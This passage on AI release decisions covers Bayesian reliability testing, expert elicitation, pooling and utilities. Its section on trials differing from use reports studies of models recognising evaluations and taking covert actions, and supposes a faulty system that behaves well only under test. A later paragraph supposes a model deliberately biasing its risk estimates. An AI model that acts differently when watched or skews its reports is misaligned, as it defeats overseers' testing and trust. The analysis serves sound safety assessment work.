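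Later writers often credited the paper with a fixed ceiling, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that they set no fixed ceiling, and that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing somebody will pay for. By then, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. They argue that once the number of trials is no longer the main constraint, doubts about the test equipment and the checking of results become the main constraint. Developers of AI models are in much the same position, since they can run millions of automated trials.

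### Assuming the worst about the prior

The answer depends heavily on the prior, but experts struggle to describe a complete distribution for p. With conservative Bayesian inference, the expert states only one or two beliefs about p, and the analyst uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, work this out for a protection system whose p is the probability of failure on demand, a demand being an occasion on which the system has to act. The expert says only that p is at most y, with confidence 1 − x. Before any testing, the worst prior that fits this statement puts probability 1 − x exactly at y, and the remaining x at 1, on a system that always fails. The expected probability of failure is then:

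x + y − xy

This is very demanding. To use 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure, an expert must be 99.91% confident that the true value is below 1 in 10,000.

A clean record helps because it rules out a system that always fails. After n clean demands, the worst place for the doubtful portion x is some value z between y and 1. If z is too high, the clean record makes it implausible, and if it is too low, it adds little to the expected failures. The analyst picks the z that maximises the posterior mean:

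[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx]

If an expert is 99% confident that p is at most 0.0005, the worst-case expected value of p is 0.0105 before testing and falls to 0.00057 after only 50 demands without a failure. Most of the 0.0105 comes from the possibility that the system fails on almost every demand, which even a short test would expose.

However many failure-free demands follow, though, the worst case never falls below y, because the pessimistic prior puts no probability between 0 and y. Bishop and colleagues remove this floor by letting the expert add a probability that the system has no faults. With enough failure-free demands, that possibility comes to dominate, however small its initial probability. They expect experts to be more comfortable with this kind of belief. An engineer can argue that a simple, formally verified program may be entirely correct,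 but it is much harder to argue that a complicated program is certainly faulty yet fails only once in ten million demands. The developer of a large AI model cannot argue from simplicity, which may be why a probability of "no dangerous fault" is so contentious for such systems.

A worst-case analysis must also state which quantity it applies to. The prior that is most pessimistic for the next demand need not be the most pessimistic for the system's whole working life, and Bishop and colleagues warn against simply raising the one-demand figure to a power to get a lifetime figure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities of future operation without failure, the quantity that matters for a system about to go into long use.

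The trials may not be independent either. An AI developer might write 100 scenarios and run ten rewordings of each. If the system always responds the same way to every rewording of a scenario, the 1,000 trials carry no more information than 100, and the 95% bound is 0.03 instead of 0.003. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative approach to trials that may be correlated.

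### The example after 1,000 clean trials

Suppose the developer runs 1,000 trials and sees no destructive action. Let q be the probability that the fault, if present, shows itself in a single trial. A system without the fault always passes, so Bayes' rule gives:

P(fault | n clean trials) = 0.02(1 − q)ⁿ / [0.02(1 − q)ⁿ + 0.98]

| How often a present fault shows itself | Probability of the fault after 1,000 clean trials | Clean trials that would bring it down to 0.001 |
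|---|---|---|
| once in 1,000 trials | 0.0074 | about 3,000 |
| once in 100,000 trials | 0.0198 | about 300,000 |

If the fault appears on average once in 1,000 trials, a faulty system has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000, and a clean record cuts the probability of a fault by more than half. If it appears once in 100,000, a faulty system has a 99% chance of passing the same 1,000 trials, nearly the same as a sound system, so a clean record barely lowers the probability of a fault.

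The developer may not know which rate applies. If it thinks the two equally likely, the clean record lowers the probability of a fault to 0.0137. If a fault is present, the chance that it is the kind that causes failures less often rises from 50% to 73%. Testing removes the faults that would have shown up soon after release and leaves the ones that would take longer.

The conservative method gives a similar result without any assumption about the rate. A clean record can be good evidence about the next use but almost no evidence about the next million. Suppose the developer claims only to be 98% confident that there is no fault. After 1,000 clean trials, the worst case for the next use is a fault that shows about once in 1,000 uses, which makes the chance of failure about 7 in a million. For the next million uses, the worst case is a fault that shows about once in 144,000 uses, which makes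 the chance of at least one failure 0.0198, barely below the prior probability of a fault, 0.02.

The fault in this example acts only in certain unusual situations, and full release gives a 0.5 chance that at least one of them arises within a year. If customers used the system ten million times in that year, this chance would correspond to about one such situation in 14 million uses. A thousand ordinary trials would almost certainly not include one, so the probability of the fault stays at 0.02 in the example.

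### Doubts about the testing itself

In these calculations the developer knows how well the trials would reveal a fault, but in practice it has to judge this too. Fenton and Neil give a small network for the safety of one software component in which the quality of the testing is uncertain. The probability that the component has at least high safety starts at 0.547. It rises only to 0.68 when testing finds very few defects, because poor testing would also find very few.

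Learning how good the testing was then matters more than the defect count did. If the testing was poor, the probability of high safety drops back to near its starting value. If it was very good, the probability rises to 99.96%, well above the required 99%. The low defect count alone raises the odds of high safety from 1.2 to 1 to about 2 to 1, while the same count from very good testing raises them to 2,500 to 1. The exact figures depend on the probabilities Fenton and Neil put into the tables, but a developer who reports a clean record without evidence of test quality has left out the deciding information.

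Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found that a record without failures can lower confidence in a safety claim. Their network combines two kinds of evidence that a protection system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands: a run of tests without failures and a formal verification that the system meets its specification. Either can mislead. The test oracle, which is the person or program that decides whether each result was right, may be faulty, and the specification may be wrong. They assume that a faulty oracle misses every failure and that the system always passes verification if the specification is wrong.

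In one of their cases, an expert is 99.6% confident in the claim before testing. The system then passes 17,921 tests, and the expert's confidence falls to 66.8%. If the specification was right, the expert expected a failure on about 1 in 2,500 demands, which is low enough to satisfy the claim but high enough to cause about seven failures during the tests. Seeing none raises the probability that the oracle is faulty from 0.6% to 47%. Because this expert thinks that a bad oracle and a bad specification tend to occur together, the probability of a bad specification also rises, from 0.4% to 33%. With a bad specification, the expert expects the system to fail on about a third of demands.

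Evidence raises the probability of a claim only if the evidence is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. In this case, a clean run had a probability of about 0.8% if the system was good enough and 98% if it was not, because the bad systems came with an oracle that could not detect their failures.

Adding a second kind of favourable evidence can also lower confidence. In another of Littlewood and Wright's cases, the expert's confidence starts at 80.0%. Passing verification alone would raise it to 96.6%, and 10,006 clean tests alone would raise it to 99.96%, but both together raise it only to 96.7%. The expert thought the system was very unlikely to be perfect, so it had less than a 1% chance of passing verification if the specification was correct, but it was certain to pass if the specification was wrong. Passing is therefore evidence that the specification is wrong, and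 this matters more after 10,006 clean tests than after none.

Littlewood and Wright found these cases by numerical search. They concede that some of the beliefs look unrealistic, such as near certainty at the outset that the specification is correct, and they don't claim that real experts hold them. They also found no case in which clean tests lowered confidence after a helpful verification, and they prove that clean tests can never lower confidence in the stronger claim that the system is perfect. In a more ordinary case, verification and testing each left a doubt of 0.12 alone and 0.045 together. Treating the two as independent and multiplying the doubts would have given 0.014.

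*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses structured arguments that an advanced AI system is safe enough for a stated use. It conjectures that high confidence in the individual claims will be very hard to reach, especially for claims about future outcomes, and suggests that several diverse arguments for the same claim might help. They may, but the developer has to check for doubts that the arguments share before combining their support. For example, if two evaluations use the same AI model as the oracle that grades the answers, they share any doubt about its accuracy.

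### When trials differ from use

Even a perfect oracle can detect failures only in the situations that come up in testing. The calculation from clean trials assumes that each kind of situation arises in testing as often as it does in use. Littlewood and Strigini think this is achievable in some industrial settings, where later use has matched predictions from tests. But they note that the same operating system's reliability varies greatly between sites, and that nobody could convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another.

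Even a small mismatch between the trials and real use can matter a great deal. Suppose a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, but only 30 of them give it access to a customer's live database. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.001 overall but 0.095 for database work, because it rests on only 30 trials. If a tenth of real uses involve a live database, the data are compatible with a failure rate of 0.0095 from database work alone, more than nine times the overall bound. If the developer knows how customers will use the system, it can correct for this by running more trials of the underrepresented kind or by giving each kind its own node in the network.

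Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for, because the system's behaviour may depend on whether it detects a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chat.

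A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or act differently when it does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, also from 2025, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues studied covert actions by OpenAI models, such as withholding or distorting information that a task called for. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be an evaluation, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less frequent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment. These findings don't give a developer the probability that its own model will recognise a particular test, but they are a reason not to assume by default that the probability is zero.

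Suppose the fault in the example would show once in 1,000 ordinary uses, but the system recognises nine tests in ten and behaves harmlessly in those. The fault then shows once in 10,000 trials, so 1,000 clean trials reduce the probability that it exists only from 0.02 to 0.0181. If the system recognised no tests, they would reduce it to 0.0074. If it recognised every test, the probability would stay at 0.02 after any number of clean trials.

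A spotless record could even raise the probability of a fault, for the same reason as in Littlewood and Wright's network. Sound systems make ordinary mistakes, and some of those will look like failures in a test. Suppose the developer starts with a 0.02 probability that the system is faulty. A fault-free system has a 50% chance of a spotless record, while a faulty one that detects every test and avoids mistakes during it is certain to have one. After a spotless record, the probability of the fault is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5) = 0.039, nearly twice the starting value.

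## Turning expert judgement into probabilities

The developer learns almost nothing about the dangerous fault from ordinary testing, so experts have to supply the 0.02 in the example. They also supply the two trigger probabilities, as well as the monitoring's failure rate of 0.2 until the developer tests its monitoring on systems that have the fault. Experts also decide which variables the network contains and where the arrows go, and they give a range for each number to show how sure they are. Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting these judgements from them in a form that a critic can check.

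The experts' workload grows quickly as a model adds uncertain factors. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 people to find nine cybersecurity experts, whom they asked about one ransomware scenario. The scenario had ten uncertain factors, each of which needed an estimate at five levels of AI capability. With four numbers per estimate and two rounds, each expert would have given 400 numbers, so the researchers skipped the probabilities that were already at least 0.85 without AI.

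Splitting a step into smaller steps makes each one easier to think about, but it can distort the combined estimate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the example of an attacker trying to get into a network. An expert who knows how often such attempts succeed can estimate the whole step and implicitly allow for methods nobody has listed. Once the modeller splits the step into named methods, the unlisted ones are left out. The experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate the parts, in which case the combined figure describes no attack that any of them had in mind.

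Experts may disagree about the structure of a Bayesian network as well as its probabilities. Nicholson, Mascaro and colleagues (2016), in *Delphi Elicitation for Strategic Risk Assessment*, built a network for tuberculosis in Australia by asking specialists first about its structure and then about its probabilities. The facilitators combined the answers into one network, sent it back, and let the specialists revise. The researchers answer the objection that experts rarely agree on a structure by arguing that they would disagree without a network too, and that drawing one makes the disagreement explicit.

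### From a question to a fitted distribution

The developer should ask experts what share of incidents the monitoring would miss in a system that has the dangerous fault, because the network requires that rate as an input.

Suppose that an engineer answers in four parts:

1. The lowest plausible share is 0.08.
2. The highest plausible share is 0.34.
3. The best guess is 0.15.
4. The engineer is 80% confident that the true share lies between 0.08 and 0.34.

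An older format fixes the confidence level in advance and asks experts for a range to match. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, but having them choose the range first and then rate their confidence in it seems to help. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the four-part format, which uses this order, in three studies of health experts and ecologists. The experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but better than earlier studies had found.

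The analyst now needs a full distribution for the share, x. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean either way. Its density is proportional to:

xᵃ⁻¹ (1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹

The peak of the curve is at (a − 1)/(a + b − 2) and the mean is a/(a + b). The analyst sets the peak at the best guess, then varies the spread until the stated range holds 80% of the probability. Here, a = 3 and b = 12 fit well, with the peak at 0.154 and 81% of the probability between 0.08 and 0.34.

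The mean of this distribution is 3/15 = 0.2, the figure in the example's table. It is higher than the engineer's best guess of 0.15 because the range extends further above that guess than below it. Murray and colleagues point out that people who give a best guess tend to report the peak of their distribution. An analyst who used 0.15 as the probability of uncontained harm would understate it by a quarter.

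The analyst can also check the fit by reading back to the engineer some implications that the engineer never stated. This fit implies about a 10% chance that the monitoring misses more than 34% of incidents, and a less than 1% chance that it misses more than half. If the engineer finds the second figure absurdly low, the distribution is wrong and the analyst should fit it again.

The expected utility still depends only on the mean, provided that the uncertain entries are independent of one another, but the width of the distribution affects how far new data move that mean. A Beta distribution with a = 3 and b = 12 carries as much weight as 15 observations, 3 of them misses. If the developer then stages 20 incidents on faulty systems and the monitoring misses 2, a rises to 5 and b to 30, and the mean falls from 0.2 to 5/35 = 0.143. For a more confident engineer with the same initial mean, say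 a = 30 and b = 120, it would fall only to 0.188.

### How the main procedures differ

A single engineer's estimate may be badly wrong, so analysts usually consult several experts. The four best-known procedures differ mainly in how the experts interact and who produces the final probability.

| Procedure | What each expert does alone | What happens between experts | Where the final number comes from |
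|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | answers anonymously, with reasons | a facilitator circulates the answers, and everyone revises, often more than once | a summary of the last round, or a consensus |
| IDEA | gives the four-part answer above | the experts discuss their answers, then revise privately once | an average of the second answers |
| SHELF | studies a shared dossier and gives a private distribution | a facilitator runs a meeting about the differences | one distribution that the group agrees on |
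| Cooke's method | gives ranges for the real questions and for test questions | no discussion of the estimates is necessary | an average weighted by test scores |

Murray and colleagues used IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which they treated as a modified form of Delphi. The main change is that the experts talk to each other, so they can find out that they read a question differently or that one of them knows of a relevant incident. They don't have to agree afterwards.

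The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) requires experts to agree on a distribution. The facilitator asks the group what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This lets an expert accept the group's distribution without giving up a different personal view. However, it also gives a persuasive or senior member more influence than averaging the experts' individual distributions would.

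Roger Cooke's method, often called the classical model, uses a formula to weight the experts. The experts answer a set of seed questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows or will soon know the answers. For each question, they give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the true value. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

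If s₁ to s₄ are the shares that actually fall in those four places and p₁ to p₄ are the expected shares, the mismatch over N questions is:

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least as large as the one observed by chance. For example, three experts might each answer ten seed questions, with their misses split evenly between the two ends of the range and their other answers split evenly around the median.

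| True answers outside the expert's 90% range | Mismatch | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 10 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Each expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the calibration and information scores, but it is zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off. If these three experts gave equally narrow ranges, the first would have about eight times the weight of the second, and the third would have practically none.

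### Whether scoring experts improves the result

Performance weights would look good on the seed questions used to set them even if the experts' scores were mostly luck. In *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), the decision analyst Robert Clemen instead removed one seed question at a time, set the weights with the rest, and scored the combined forecast on the removed question. Across 14 studies, he found that performance weights had no statistically significant advantage over equal weights.

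Cooke objected that this test is biased. When the analyst removes a question, the experts who did worst on it gain weight, because their bad answers no longer count against them. The test then scores the combination on that same question.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, compared performance weighting with equal weighting in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weighting won in 32 studies when it was scored on the same questions that were used to set the weights. It won in 26 when they used 80% of the questions to set the weights and scored the result on the others. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of 26 or more wins would be about 0.001.

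That is decent evidence that differences between experts persist from one question to the next. But the measure multiplies calibration by information, and on the held-out questions the performance-weighted combinations were worse calibrated than the equal-weighted ones. They scored higher overall because their ranges were much more informative. This trade-off is awkward for a release decision, because a narrow range that misses the truth slightly more often may leave out the bad case.

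Seed questions need known answers, which are not always available. Murray and colleagues had none for their ransomware scenario, so they checked whether the experts who differed most from the group also gave wider ranges. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline on the form, apparently without considering it. These checks can expose carelessness, but a group whose members share the same error can still pass them.

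Planting errors is another way to check whether reviewers are paying attention. Murray and colleagues sent one cybersecurity expert twelve baseline probabilities with written rationales, three of which they had falsified. He objected to all three. A single reviewer is weak evidence about reviewers in general, but any developer could repeat the exercise with little effort.

### Groups that build whole networks

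In most projects a specialist builds the network and experts fill it in. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes software that lets a group with no background in Bayesian networks build one together. The full training takes about four hours. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, funded the early development of the software, whose name stands for "Bayesian argumentation via Delphi".

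A group consists of analysts and one facilitator. They explore the problem, choose variables, draw arrows between them, fill in the probability tables, test the network on scenarios, and write a report. At each step, analysts must publish their own attempt before they can see anyone else's. They normally work under pseudonyms and can't send each other private messages, so that everyone sees the same discussion. The facilitator assembles a group version from the analysts' contributions and should avoid adding new material. Groups can also rate the individual solutions and submit the highest-rated one.

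Two trials tested the BARD software. In one, 29 people used a solo version on three probability problems, each containing a tempting fallacy, while 30 others received general training in reasoning and used ordinary office software. Independent raters, who did not know which condition each report came from, gave the BARD users substantially higher scores. In the other trial, which lasted five weeks, groups of up to eight analysts with a facilitator outperformed individuals who had good pen-and-paper methods on all three problems.

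The second result is hard to interpret because groups may beat individuals with any tool, and the researchers acknowledge that they lacked the resources to run a third condition in which groups worked without BARD. Many people also dropped out. Of the 198 who started in groups, 145 took part in all five weeks, compared with 23 of the 44 who started as individuals.

Both trials used problems that raters could mark against a model answer. They are evidence that the software helps people draw correct conclusions from the information they are given. Neither trial tested whether it would help people estimate the probability of an unseen fault more accurately.

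### Pooling three judgements about the fault

Suppose the developer asks three experts for the probability that its system contains the dangerous fault, and keeps this record of their answers:

| Expert | Probability | Reason given | Evidence seen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, employed by the developer | 0.005 | no such fault in four earlier versions | records of those versions | 2 March |
| B, an outside engineer | 0.02 | the same, but the training method has changed | the same records and a description of the training | 9 March |
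| C, an outside security researcher | 0.08 | found a related fault in a similar system | C's own tests of that system | 9 March |

The arithmetic mean is (0.005 + 0.02 + 0.08)/3 = 0.035. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product, is 0.02. The probability of uncontained harm under full release is therefore 0.0035 with the arithmetic mean and 0.002 with the geometric mean, even though the evidence about the system is the same.

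The arithmetic mean is appropriate when one of the three experts is right and nobody can tell which, so each has a one-in-three chance of being right. The mean depends mostly on the highest figure, here C's, which supplies 76% of the total. It can't fall below a third of C's figure, however low the other two are.

The geometric mean treats the answers as noisy estimates of one quantity, each as likely to be four times too high as four times too low. A very low answer affects it much more than it affects the arithmetic mean. If A had said 0.00001, the geometric mean would drop to 0.0025 while the arithmetic mean stayed at 0.033, and an answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero whatever the other experts said. The arithmetic mean is the safer default when a single confident optimist could get a dangerous system cleared for release.

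The rules also differ when new evidence comes in. Applying Bayes' rule before pooling rather than after changes the result for the arithmetic mean, but not for the geometric mean of the odds, which here gives a probability of 0.0203. Suppose a clean test record is 0.37 times as likely with the fault as without it. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first gives 0.0132, and updating each expert's probability first gives 0.0134. The results differ because C thought a clean record less likely than the others did, so the record counts slightly against C, but averaging the updated probabilities with equal weights leaves this out. The gap is small here but grows with the strength of the evidence.

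A network adds a further complication because the same experts fill in several tables, and their answers may be correlated. Suppose A, B and C put the monitoring's failure rate at 0.05, 0.2 and 0.35. The mean is still 0.2, and multiplying it by the mean probability of the fault, 0.035, gives a 0.007 chance that the fault is present and the monitoring would miss it. Multiplying each expert's two estimates before averaging gives 0.01075, which is 54% higher, because the expert who thinks the fault is most likely also gives the monitoring the highest failure rate. Murray and colleagues preserve such correlations by repeatedly drawing an expert at random and taking every factor from that expert's answers.

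A developer that stored only 0.035 could not change the pooling rule, see what decision each expert's figure implies, or find out that A and B had used the same records. It might also count evidence twice, which the "evidence seen" column prevents. For example, if an expert has already lowered a figure from 0.02 to 0.0074 after reading the test results, applying Bayes' rule to those results again would lower it to 0.0028.

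The recorded reasons and dates help show which estimates to revise when something changes. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on wanted modellers to track the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them and the confidence in them. They generally agreed that updates should follow new evidence, such as a more capable model or an unfamiliar kind of attack, and not just a fixed schedule. If a fifth version of the developer's system turns out to have the fault, A's reason and most of B's no longer hold, but C's still does. Nicholson and colleagues included fields for sources and their reliability in BARD, but they note that there is no accepted standard for this kind of record.

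### Shared evidence, interested experts and unprecedented events

Matching opinions should count for more when they rest on independent evidence. Suppose three reviewers each start with a probability of 0.1 for a fault and each lower it to 0.02. If they all read the same report, the combined probability should still be 0.02, because there is only one piece of evidence. If they examined different parts of the system and their evidence is independent, Bayes' rule gives about 0.0007. Taking the arithmetic or geometric mean of their probabilities gives 0.02 in both cases, which is far too cautious when the evidence is independent.

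Complete independence is rare, since experts in a small field read the same papers and know the same incidents. If every pair of experts has errors with correlation ρ, then averaging n equally good experts is worth about as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, ten experts provide about as much information as 1.8 independent experts, and no number of them provides more than two independent experts would. A panel of two may gain more from adding one expert who has seen different evidence than from adding eight who have seen the same evidence.

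Expert A's employment raises a different problem. The developer's staff stand to gain from a release, but they also know things about the system that outsiders cannot, and excluding them would lose that knowledge. One compromise is for employees to supply evidence and answer questions while outsiders supply the probabilities. If A's figure is included, the developer can also report the result without it. Dropping A raises the arithmetic mean from 0.035 to 0.05 and the geometric mean from 0.02 to 0.04. Outsiders may have conflicts of interest too, and Jackson and colleagues warn against letting an organisation audit a developer to which it has provided services.

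Even a disinterested expert may be little help in estimating the probability of an event that nobody has experienced. Seed questions about ordinary software failures could identify the best-calibrated engineers, but those engineers may not be calibrated about a kind of failure that has never happened. Workshop participants raised a similar doubt about superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting political and economic events. Superforecasters may do as well as specialists on some questions, but it is still unclear whether they can judge how much a particular AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

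An analyst can usually do no better than to ask about the parts of the event that people have seen and say which parts are guesses. If an expert can offer only a single belief, such as 98% confidence that there is no fault, conservative Bayesian inference can still use it. Unfamiliar losses are harder to estimate than unfamiliar probabilities because losses have no upper limit. Murray and colleagues concede that their best guesses and ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss, so these estimates probably understate the total risk when rare cases are enormously worse than typical ones. They recommend modelling those rare cases separately.

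### Language models as experts

Experts are scarce and slow, while a language model can fill in a probability table in seconds. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models do this, using 80 published networks in fields from medicine to finance. They gave several models each network's structure and a description of each variable, asked them to supply every table entry, and measured how far the results were from the published tables.

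Most of the language models came closer to the published probabilities than a uniform table, which gives every state the same probability. Asking about one state at a time usually worked better than asking for a whole distribution. The models did no better than the uniform table on a network for predicting industrial dust explosions, which was the network closest to a safety case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well where the published probabilities were near 0 or 1 and poorly elsewhere, a sign of overconfidence.

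The model's answers were more useful as a starting point to be updated with data. The researchers treated each answer as a number of imaginary observations, as the engineer's Beta distribution counted as 15, and added a few samples drawn from the published network. Combined with only three samples, the answers came closer to the published tables than 30 samples did alone. With 10,000 samples, the data came closest without the answers.

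A uniform table gives a dangerous fault an even chance of existing, so it is easy to beat. Nafar and colleagues did not compare the models with human experts, and they could not rule out that the models had seen the published networks in training. They also caution that beating a uniform table does not qualify a model for safety-critical use. The systems they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

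Murray and colleagues compared a language model with people. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts, such as a leader of simulated attacks on large companies, and asked it the ransomware questions that nine human experts had answered. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply through the risk model, the human estimates of how much AI increases the total risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

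Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but the simulated experts' predictions were sometimes inconsistent. They predicted that an AI system able to do harder tasks would help attackers less than a weaker one, although the instructions said that the stronger system could also do all the easier tasks. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this agreement deserves little weight because they were five personas of one model and shared all their training data. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the five provide as much information as 1.1 independent experts.

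Where a language model lacks relevant knowledge, a little from a human may improve its estimates considerably. *HapBO* (2026) tested language models as a source of priors for Bayesian optimisation, a method of finding the best settings for an experiment in few trials. In one specialised case from neuroscience, the model's own prior brought no improvement. After the researchers added one informative sentence from a human, the search matched the standard method's final result in less than half as many trials. This is only one case, but it suggests using specialists to inform a model's estimates before paying them to produce hundreds of their own.

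Jackson and colleagues object that when a language model estimates the risk from language models, the estimator and the system it assesses have the same origin. Better accuracy on ordinary questions would not remove this problem. A blind spot that hides a fault in the developer's system could also lead a related model to give that fault a low probability, and a capable enough model might deliberately bias its estimates. Scoring the model on seed questions, as in Cooke's method, would detect general overconfidence, provided that the answers became public only after its training ended, but it would not detect a bias confined to questions about systems like itself.

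## Putting values on benefits and harms

Experts can estimate how likely the developer's system is to cause uncontained harm, but their expertise doesn't determine how much benefit would justify the risk. That is a value judgement, which the decision maker has to express as a utility for each outcome. The network gives a one in 500 chance of uncontained harm under full release. Whether this is too high depends on how bad the harm would be, what customers would gain, and whose gains and losses count.

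### Measuring utility with gambles

Expected utility weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, so the utilities have to come from choices that involve risk. The analyst picks a best and a worst outcome, gives them utilities of 1 and 0, and asks whether the decision maker would rather have some intermediate outcome for certain or a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. The analyst adjusts p until the decision maker finds the two options equally attractive. The utility of the intermediate outcome is then p.

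In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices meet four conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. The decision maker must be able to rank any two options, and the rankings must not run in a circle. No outcome may be so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs every benefit. And if the decision maker prefers A to B, mixing the same chance of some third outcome into both must not reverse the preference.

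Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which choice is best. A utility of 10 therefore has meaning only relative to the other values on the scale.

### The values in the example

Suppose the developer tries to count the gains and losses of everyone its system affects. The developer assigns a utility of 0 to holding the system back. A year of full release adds 10, and a year of restricted release adds 4. A contained incident subtracts 50, and an uncontained one subtracts 5,000. For simplicity, the benefit counts in full even in a year with an incident.

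| Outcome within a year | Full release | Restricted release | Holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Contained incident | −40 | −46 | cannot happen |
| Uncontained harm | −4,990 | −4,996 | cannot happen |

If the benefit of full release is valued at 10 and the loss from uncontained harm at 5,000, full release and holding back are equally good when the chance of uncontained harm is 10/5,000, or 1 in 500, leaving contained incidents aside. The network's estimate for full release is also 1 in 500, so the expected benefit and the expected loss from uncontained harm cancel out. A regulator that applied the same ratio to 500 such systems would accept an average of one uncontained harm a year in return for the benefits of all 500.

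The developer can also express the ratio in lives. If a trouble-free year of full release is worth $100 million and preventing a death is worth $10 million, one unit of utility corresponds to one death, and uncontained harm is as bad as 5,000 deaths. A developer that has 50,000 deaths in mind has set the disutility of uncontained harm ten times too low.

Few people can intuitively judge a 1 in 500 chance of disaster, so the analyst can split the question into two comparisons with larger probabilities. The developer's values imply that it would accept up to a 1 in 5 chance of a contained incident in return for the benefit of full release. They also imply that a contained incident that is sure to happen is as bad as a 1 in 100 chance of uncontained harm. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1 in 500 again. If the developer says, when asked directly, that it would accept only a 1 in 5,000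 chance of uncontained harm, its answers conflict and it has to revise at least one of them.

### Money, risk aversion and severity scores

If utility equals profit, as in the reactor problem, a loss of $10 billion is exactly ten times as bad as a loss of $1 billion, even if only the larger one would bankrupt the firm. A risk-averse firm prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. Analysts often represent this with the formula:

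U(x) = −exp(−x/R)

Here x is the amount of money and R is the firm's risk tolerance. R is roughly the largest amount for which the firm would accept an even chance of winning R or losing half of R.

After an excellent test result, the advanced reactor's average profit is $10.04 billion, against $7.76 billion for the conventional one. A firm with a risk tolerance of $20 billion would still build the advanced reactor. A firm with a risk tolerance of $10 billion would build the conventional one, because it would value that reactor the same as a certain $7.55 billion and the advanced reactor the same as a certain $7.15 billion.

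Utilities that come from choices between gambles already include the decision maker's attitude to risk, so multiplying the harm by a safety factor afterwards counts the same caution twice. It is less clear how risk-averse a public body should be. A government can spread ordinary losses over many projects and taxpayers, which is a reason for it to be nearly risk-neutral about them. This reasoning fails when everyone relies on the same faulty system, because the losses then occur at the same time.

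Treating severity scores as utilities can misstate expected harm. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave probabilities for five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Suppose that one system is certain to cause level 3 harm, while another has equal chances of causing level 1 and level 5. Both have an average score of 3, but if each level is ten times as bad as the one below it, the second system's expected harm is about 50 times the first's.

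A single level can also cover very different losses. Catastrophic harm in the MIT study could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. If those two thresholds were equally bad, each death would be valued at $100,000, roughly a hundredth of the figure US agencies have commonly used. This barely affects the study's main finding, that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of reaching the top level within five years, but it makes the scores unsuitable for an expected utility calculation.

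### Combining several kinds of value

A release can affect lives, money, privacy and much else. The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard methods for combining such attributes in a 1976 book. The simplest is a sum:

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

Each u runs from 0 at the worst level of its attribute to 1 at the best, and the weights k add up to 1.

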